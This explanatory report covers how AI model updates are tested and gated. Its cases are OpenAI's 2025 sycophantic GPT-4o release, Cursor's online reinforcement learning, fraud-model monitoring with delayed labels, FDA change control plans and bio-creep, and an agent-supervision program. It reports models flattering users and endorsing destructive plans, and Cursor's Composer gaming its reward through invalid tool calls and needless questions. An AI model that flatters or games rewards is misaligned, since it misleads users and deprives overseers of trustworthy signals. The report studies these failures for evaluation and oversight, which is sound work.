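The candidate went through four main kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations** score a model's answers to prepared prompts. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good.
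- **Hands-on testing** lets experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- **A/B tests** give the new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

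None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

The people in charge then chose to go with good numbers over a few testers' unease, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The process therefore failed at a human decision, even though the testers' judgement had been its best check.

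| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | The fault is clear from monitoring, and late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes the fuller account |

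The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Developers can change it quickly, but it influences a model less than further training does, so OpenAI used it only to reduce the harm until the rollback was complete.

### How a worse model passed both tests

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explains the A/B results, since the tests recorded only how users reacted at the time. Someone who hears that a risky plan is brilliant may be pleased that day and regret the plan months later.

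The offline tests had a similar gap. They judged individual answers by qualities that usually please users, such as helpfulness and personality, and had no score for flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models tailor their answers to the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving the answers. If two tests reward the same quirk, a model can score higher on both without becoming more useful.

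As with a faulty benchmark, more data would not have helped. Suppose 60% of users approve of honest answers and 70% approve of flattering ones. In a trial with 10,000 ratings for each version, the flattering version would lead by about 15 standard errors and easily pass PACE or the Statistical Gödel Machine.

The A/B test also used thumbs ratings, the same kind of evidence that had helped to train the model. If users tend to reward agreement, the new ratings share this bias with the old ones, even though they came from people using the candidate model and so memorised answers can't explain the result. Held-out evidence for a valid revision has to use a different measure as well as different examples, such as an expert's judgement of whether the advice was sound.

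Releasing an update to a few users first limits the number of people it can harm, but a small trial reveals only effects that developers measure and that appear before the trial ends. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, a one-week trial with 50,000 users would probably include no such case. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a full release would harm about 5,000 of them in a week. Sycophancy was much more common than that, but the trial still missed it because the developers had no metric for it.

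The fault became obvious soon after the full release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. Such complaints describe particular answers, so they can expose a fault that an average rating hides.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

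OpenAI's two accounts announced these changes to how it trains and releases models:

- Treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.
- Give more weight to hands-on testing.
- Add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve the offline and A/B tests in general.
- Let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release.
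- Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on feedback.
- Announce even small updates, and list their known limitations.

OpenAI had added sycophancy tests by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.052 for the new default model on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

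These results need some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scoring method produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to score well on it. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, but they also depend on how well the scorer detects flattery.

By July 2026, OpenAI had also made its offline tests more realistic. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), staff took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrite the last reply in each, and used automatic labels to estimate how often it would break content rules after release. The only clear changes they predicted were a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in disallowed mental-health replies from 0.03% to 0.02%. When they simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way, their estimates typically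 differed from the rates in its real conversations by a factor of 1.2.

Those figures concern disallowed content, but the same method could count flattering replies before anyone receives them. It would still miss effects that build up over a conversation, because the new model writes only one reply and the user never responds to it.

The published scores show that OpenAI now measures sycophancy and tests on more realistic material. They can't show whether OpenAI would let a tester's unease stop the launch of an update that users like, which is the decision it got wrong in April 2025.

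Other developers also measure sycophancy directly. A 2026 Anthropic study, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, examined conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, and gave only as much praise as an idea deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

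### Training on user behaviour several times a day

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, trains those models on its users' behaviour and releases new versions many times a week. One of its models, Tab, suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

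0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The suggestion is therefore worth showing only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions.

The training method needs feedback on the current model because reactions to an older version do not directly show how users would respond to the new one. Cursor therefore has to release each version to collect data for the next, a process that took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. As a result, users see versions that nobody has yet tested on people.

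The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers gave both models the same opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. This reward would also count an accepted suggestion as a success even if the programmer found an error in it the following week.

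Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model's weights.
3. It runs the candidate on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
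4. If the results are good, it releases the candidate.

In an A/B test, the trained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence than the user's first reaction, because the user has had time to run the program. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these small differences are.

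### Two ways the reward went wrong

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. The first fault arose because Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

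The second fault was harder to spot because asking the user questions is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. A good assistant should ask when a request is unclear, but this reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking, and without a correction it would have made far fewer edits. The team noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

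Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such faults easier to catch, because a programmer who needs working code will complain if the model cheats, while cheating on a simulated task only raises the model's score. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward reflects what users want.

The GPT-4o update shows why that condition matters. A programmer can see that Composer has asked a fourth question and written no code, but someone who receives undeserved praise has little reason to object. Both of Composer's known faults also changed something Cursor could count. But if Composer started writing code that worked but was hard to maintain, users might keep the edits for months, and the reward would rise.

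Avoiding user feedback does not remove the problem. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Cursor reports that training on so many artificial tasks led the model to game the reward in unexpected ways.

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass the gate. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release about 100 versions in three weeks. With a total error budget of 5%, the Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule would allot only 0.000005 to the hundredth test. Jackson and colleagues describe no error budget for the series. A bad version also produces the data for the next one, much as a faulty record in an agent's memory leads to others, so it is important to catch a fault within hours.

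### When the outcome arrives months later

Composer's users usually react within an hour. A bank may wait weeks or months to learn that it approved a fraudulent payment, because the customer has to notice and report it. Until then, the bank can monitor only the data it already has, such as payment details and the model's scores.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studies what this kind of monitoring can detect. The paper uses "concept drift" more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. For example, 1 in 100 purchases of a $200 phone made from a new device might be fraudulent in January, and 10 in 100 in June. If the purchases look the same in both months, a fixed model gives them the same scores. Any monitor that uses only the purchases and the scores must therefore give the same reading, however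 much worse the model has become.

To test this, Solozobov used 590,540 online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day periods. In one experiment, he relabelled more and more of the frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%, and left the transaction details alone. His monitors, which tracked those details, the model's scores and its uncertainty, didn't detect the change in any of the five periods. When he altered the transaction details, with or without changing the labels, the monitors detected the change in all five.

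The failure was certain because only the labels had changed and the monitors had no access to them. The experiment therefore illustrates the logical limit but does not show how often real fraud changes this way. Criminals who change their methods may leave traces in the data. Solozobov also tested only three of the seven kinds of monitor he proposes. The other four include comparing several models and tracking customer complaints.

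Solozobov also offers a score, S, for how well the available evidence supports decisions about the model. It does not measure the model's accuracy. In the fraud study, the formula is:

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

- C, completeness, is the share of decisions whose outcomes are known.
- F, freshness, falls as the latest known outcomes get older. It is about 0.55 after 30 days and 0.30 after 60.
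- R, reliability, is the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.
- P, representativeness, measures how closely current transactions resemble the original ones.
- A is 1 as long as C is at least 0.6 and R at least 0.15. Below either limit it shrinks in proportion, so that fresh data cannot make up for missing outcomes or a failing model.

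After 30 days without added drift, for instance, C was 0.880, F was 0.549, R was 0.178 and P was 0.650. A was 1, so S was 0.524. Solozobov treats 0.8 or more as sufficient and anything below 0.5 as too little.

In a separate simulation, S fell to 0.242 by day 60 when both the overall fraud rate and the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed. Without drift, S fell to 0.418 over the same period, dropping below 0.5 after about 32 days only because the evidence was aging. The evidence was therefore inadequate in both cases.

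These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The simulator has built-in rates of decline, so the gap between 0.242 and 0.418 comes from Solozobov's assumptions, not data from a real bank. The model was also weak, with a starting F1 score of only 0.133, which put R below its limit from the first day. A better model or slower ageing would give different dates.

Whatever the exact figures, a bank has to find out what happened to some of its transactions instead of relying on monitors alone. Solozobov tentatively suggests doing this at least every 30 days, but payment companies often wait 120 days or more for complete outcomes. Early fraud reports can help, but they over-represent the frauds that customers notice quickly. A random sample avoids this bias but has to be large. At a fraud rate of 3.5%, a random sample of 500 transactions would include about 17 frauds. If the model had caught half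 of them, the estimated catch rate would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

A chatbot developer who wants to train on long-term satisfaction faces the same delay. If it takes 60 days to learn whether advice was good, a product that updates every five hours could release 288 versions before the first result arrives. A user may have talked to dozens of those versions, so a bad outcome would be hard to trace to any one of them. The developer could keep a small group of users on a single version for 60 days and compare their outcomes with everyone else's, but that group would miss any real improvements in the meantime.

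## Medical software with changes approved in advance

Medical regulators traditionally went further and kept every user on a single version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved machine-learning software only in a "locked" form, and manufacturers generally needed a new review to retrain it. Locking prevents drift, but the software can't learn from the patients it encounters after approval, and it goes out of date as patients and equipment change. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe planned changes and, once it had approved the description, make those changes without further review.

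The proposal did not specify how a manufacturer should decide which changes to keep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019; published in Biometrics in 2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon treat this decision as an automatic gate. They assume the manufacturer may propose any change, including ones that make the software worse. Some of these are honest mistakes, but a company can also profit from changes that improve nothing. Competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing, and customers may pay more for a version advertised as new and improved.

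### How small losses add up

Developers of medical software usually report two measures: sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update that detects many more strokes may also raise slightly more false alarms, so a gate shouldn't require every measure to improve. Feng and colleagues therefore allow a small loss, up to a limit called the non-inferiority margin. They accept an update if it loses no more than the margin on any measure and improves on at least one.

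Repeated use of such a margin can cause a problem known in drug trials as bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of approvals can lead to a drug that is much worse than the first.

Suppose that stroke-detection software finds 90% of strokes, and the gate approves a faster update if it loses no more than one percentage point compared with the latest version. If each update is slightly faster but finds one point fewer of the strokes, the gate approves every one. After ten updates the software finds 80% of strokes, so it misses 200 in every 1,000 instead of 100. A comparison with the original version would have shown a loss beyond the margin at the second update.

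None of the ten approvals is a statistical error, because the example assumes that the gate measures every loss exactly. A larger test would not stop the decline and could even speed it up. A manufacturer has to prove that a loss is within the margin, and testing more patients makes this easier when the true loss is 0.9 points. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this kind of creep by accepting only candidates that beat the incumbent.

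Sensitivity and specificity can both fall even if every update improves one of them. If each odd-numbered update lowers sensitivity by one point and raises specificity by half a point, and each even-numbered update lowers specificity by one point and raises sensitivity by half a point, both will be 2.5 points lower after ten updates.

### Which version to compare an update with

The simplest remedy is to compare each update with the original version. In the stroke example, the gate would then reject the second update and every later one. But the software could still lose any gains made since approval. If earlier updates have raised sensitivity from 70% to 80%, an update that lowers it back to 70% still passes, as long as it beats the original on another measure.

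Feng and colleagues instead require an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. Unless a test wrongly approves an update, the software can never fall more than one margin below its best approved result on any measure. They call an approval bad if the update fails this standard, so bio-creep counts as an error even when each update looks harmless on its own.

They build two policies on this definition. The first limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent rounds:

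1. The manufacturer proposes an update, and the gate assigns it an error allowance.
2. The gate tests the update on patients whose data arrive after the proposal, so the manufacturer can't have fitted the update to the test.
3. It compares the update with the approved versions in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the update fails.
4. It approves the update only if it passes them all.
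5. It keeps the sum of the allowances in the window below a fixed limit, which is 0.2 in the simulations.

The gate doesn't need to divide the allowance among the comparisons in the third step. It can approve a bad update only if the update passes the first comparison it should fail, and the allowance already limits the chance of that mistake.

The second policy tolerates more bad approvals while the software is improving. It uses the ratio

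bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

where a benchmark is an approved version that beats the previous benchmark on at least one measure and is no worse on any. Two bad approvals and three new benchmarks give a ratio of 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. If each bad approval costs as much as each good one gains, a ratio below one half means that the software is no worse than when it started. The policy limits this ratio on average, along with a similar one for false benchmarks.

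Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals. It could alternate between two versions, each slightly better than the other on a different measure, and get an approval for every switch.

### What the policies did in simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each policy 50 times on simulated software, with a margin of five points. In the first set-up, the proposals got steadily worse, each losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other. In the second, they improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between worsening and improving every ten rounds. In the third, each proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures. The table gives sensitivity at the end of the run for the first two set-ups. For the third, it gives the average over the run, because every policy that allowed updates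 ended at about 80%.

| Policy | Declining proposals | Alternating proposals | Large gains (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

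Bio-creep appeared when the gate compared progressively worse proposals with only the latest version. The gate approved about nine updates per run, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points. The two strict policies approved about one update and lost about one point.

The comparison with the original prevented this decline. With alternating proposals, however, it approved about 42 updates per run and ended five points below the strict policies, because it let the software lose its earlier gains.

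The main drawback of the strict policies was that they delayed improvements. In another set-up, a manufacturer retrained a model on a growing set of patients. All the updating policies ended with a sensitivity of at least 95%, but average sensitivity over the run was 82.5% with a limit on the number of bad approvals and 92.2% with no gate. Patients who used the software before an update was approved would have had the less accurate version.

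The simulations show that creep can occur, but not how often it would. Its frequency depends on what manufacturers propose. When the proposals alternated, the lenient policy of comparing with the latest version did slightly better than either strict policy.

### Why a strict policy ends up approving little

The window determines how long the gate can keep approving updates. With a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 rounds, each update could have an allowance of about 0.013 indefinitely, because the gate recovers each allowance once its test leaves the window. Without a window, the gate never recovers an allowance, so equal allowances over 200 rounds would be 0.001 each. In an endless run, they would have to shrink towards zero, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget, and the gate would reject more and more real improvements. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", and Wu and colleagues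 credit Feng's group with identifying it in model updates before they did.

A window avoids alpha-death by weakening the guarantee. A limit of 0.2 in any 15 rounds allows an average of two or three bad approvals over 200 rounds. Feng and colleagues conclude that none of their automatic policies can both limit errors indefinitely and approve good changes quickly. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic gate handling updates in between.

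These guarantees also assume that the data don't change over time, or at least that good versions stay better than bad ones. In the last set-up, the proposed versions were worse than the current one on average but better at certain times, as a model suited only to winter patients might be. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals accepted fewer than one update per run on average, yet the software ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably constant before using either strict policy. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that can limit errors when the data do change.

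### The FDA's change control plans

Congress gave the FDA's idea a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and the FDA authorises or rejects both together. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts.

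ContaCT is software that alerts a specialist when a brain scan seems to show a blocked artery. It had 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity when it was approved. Suppose its manufacturer wants to retrain it for two new models of scanner.

- **The description of modifications** lists the specific changes and the performance each must achieve. Here it might promise at least 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity on scans from the new machines.
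- **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. It might require 1,000 test scans from hospitals that supplied no training data.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. Retraining might make the software worse on older scanners, for example, so the protocol would test those separately.

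In the 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA asks for held-out test data, generally from several sites that supplied no data for training or tuning the model.

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. It still needs a new submission for a significant change outside the plan, such as extending ContaCT from detecting blocked arteries to detecting bleeding. A listed change also needs one if it can't meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. If the retrained software reaches only 85% sensitivity, the manufacturer can't lower the requirement to 85% and release it. Minor changes that never needed a submission still don't need one.

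The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from the plan would generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court order.

According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model without restriction.

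### Whether a plan prevents bio-creep

Whether a plan prevents bio-creep depends on what its acceptance criteria compare each update against. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device, on patients not included in the training data. These fixed targets stop a series of updates from lowering overall performance below the original standard, but they would not stop an update from reversing earlier gains.

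For each subgroup of patients, by contrast, the protocol required the manufacturer to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one. This comparison produced bio-creep in the simulations. Sensitivity in a small subgroup could fall by a point with each update while overall sensitivity hardly changed. Also comparing each update with the original in every subgroup would detect this decline.

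US law has one safeguard against creep between products. Manufacturers bring many new devices to market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it authorised before any changes under the plan. A manufacturer therefore can't use a series of small losses under its plan to lower the standard for its competitors or for its own next product. But the new device can serve as the comparison for a later one, so creep is still possible over several authorisations.

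Regulators may not notice a slow decline in performance after release. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI on the market, points out that gradual degradation is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. Delayed outcomes make a decline even harder to detect. GRAIL, a company that Feng and colleagues use as an example, was checking a blood test for cancer against diagnoses made up to 30 months later.

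### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the new option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The low number is partly due to timing, since the FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 and did not issue final guidance until December 2024.

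The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe their plans in public documents. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a summary should cover the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements, and how the manufacturer will tell users about an update. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports how much the 43 plans disclosed:

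| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The FDA reviews the full plan, so a gap in the public record does not mean that the agency approved an incomplete one. But outsiders often can't check the full plan. To judge whether a plan allows bio-creep, a hospital would need to know how much performance loss the plan permits and which version updates are compared with. A public summary could mention a protocol without giving either.

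Of the plans that said how users would learn about changes, 70% relied on new labelling or instructions and 33% on a notice in the software itself. Under most of these plans, a doctor who doesn't reread the instructions could miss a change.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are not yet known. One barrier may be that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. The FDA still seems committed to the approach. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the agency recently refused to exempt computer-aided detection software from review before sale and reaffirmed change control plans as its preferred way to manage later changes.

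### Rules in the European Union and China

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. The provider of a high-risk system, a category that includes much medical AI, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment.

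The Act is less specific than the FDA's guidance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. The Act's term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate law on medical devices, so a manufacturer may have to assess the same update under two standards. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a proposal to add change control plans to the medical device law. These plans would help only with changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and manufacturers of the most innovative systems often can't anticipate them.

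Article 15 addresses a different danger, that a system may learn from the effects of its own output. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose software warns doctors about patients likely to develop sepsis. The doctors treat those patients early, and many never become seriously ill. If the hospital records the warnings about them as false alarms and retrains the software on the records, the software learns to stop warning about patients like the ones it helped. Tests on the same records would show an improvement. A change control plan would catch this only if its protocol checked how treatment had affected the labels.

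The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the Act's high-risk rules, including these duties, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

China's regulator also requires manufacturers to lock their algorithms, but it has a different test for updates. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a major change and needs a new submission if performance differs significantly from its level at the last registration. This fixed reference point protects against bio-creep because small losses since registration are added together.

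However, the Chinese rule's statistical test puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. It treats a change as minor unless the data show a clear difference, whereas the FDA's Fibresolve plan required the manufacturer to show that any loss was small. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 200 ill patients, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would not be statistically significant. A manufacturer with a small test set could therefore treat a serious loss as a minor change.

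### A software agent that can edit only its own policy

Software developers can also enforce limits of this kind in code. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes Antahkarana, a program that supervises the actions of AI agents. It scores each proposed action for risk and novelty. The score and a set of policy rules determine whether the program allows the action, sends a notification or blocks it. In its first form, self-revision could change only those rules:

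1. The proposer writes a change in a restricted format, which can express a new threshold or a newly blocked category of action but has no terms for the tests or the gate. It therefore can't even formulate a change to the procedure that judges it.
2. A fixed pipeline tests the changed policy on a collection of malicious instructions and compares it with the current policy on recorded cases.
3. The pipeline checks whether the change had its predicted effect on the recorded cases, and rejects the change if it didn't.
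4. The pipeline works out whether the change makes the policy stricter or looser, whatever the proposer claims. A stricter policy that passes takes effect automatically, while a looser one needs a person's approval.
5. The system records the evidence for the change, the test report, who or what approved it, and which version of the policy was in force for every later decision.

In Soni's demonstration, the system responded to some near misses by lowering the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, so an action that scored 0.7 would now cause a notification. The change took effect without human approval because it made the policy stricter.

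One accepted change is very weak evidence for the gate, because a gate that accepted everything would have produced the same result. It does not show how often the pipeline lets useless changes through or rejects good ones. Soni also does not report whether the extra notifications were useful in operation.

The rule that lets the system tighten its policy on its own could also lead to creep. Two more steps of the same size would lower the threshold to 0.17. The program might then send a notification for almost every action, and the people who receive the notifications might stop reading them. The comparison on recorded cases should block a step that adds false alarms, but only if those cases resemble the system's current work.

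Medical software usually has no safe direction of this kind. Lowering the threshold in a stroke detector finds more strokes but also sends more healthy patients for urgent examination, and raising it does the reverse. Feng and colleagues therefore set a margin for each measure instead of classing changes as strict or loose.

Soni offers stronger evidence that agents can't bypass the policy. A checker went through all 291 states of a simplified model of the program and found no way for an action to go ahead without permission. When Soni deliberately broke the model, the checker found the fault. But the model leaves out the learned component that scores actions. If that component scores a dangerous action at 0.3, the action triggers no notification at either threshold.

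A later version of Antahkarana can change more than its policy. In one run, a small language model went from 20% to 70% accuracy on held-out questions after adopting a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model sound more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. The gate requires a strict gain, but Soni doesn't mention a margin for noise, so smaller gains could be due to luck, as in greedy acceptance. Soni acknowledges that all these results come from his own tests and plans to invite outsiders to attack the system.

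The records that Antahkarana keeps would help against bio-creep if someone compared versions far apart in the series. In the stroke example, each of the ten updates would leave an entry with a passed test, so a reviewer reading the entries one at a time would find nothing wrong. If the manufacturer had also kept every version, the reviewer could run the original and the tenth update on the same scans and find the ten-point loss. Gong and colleagues add that identifying cumulative harm requires examining the intermediate states as well as the final one. Testing those versions here would show that the loss came from all ten updates, so undoing the latest would recover only one point.
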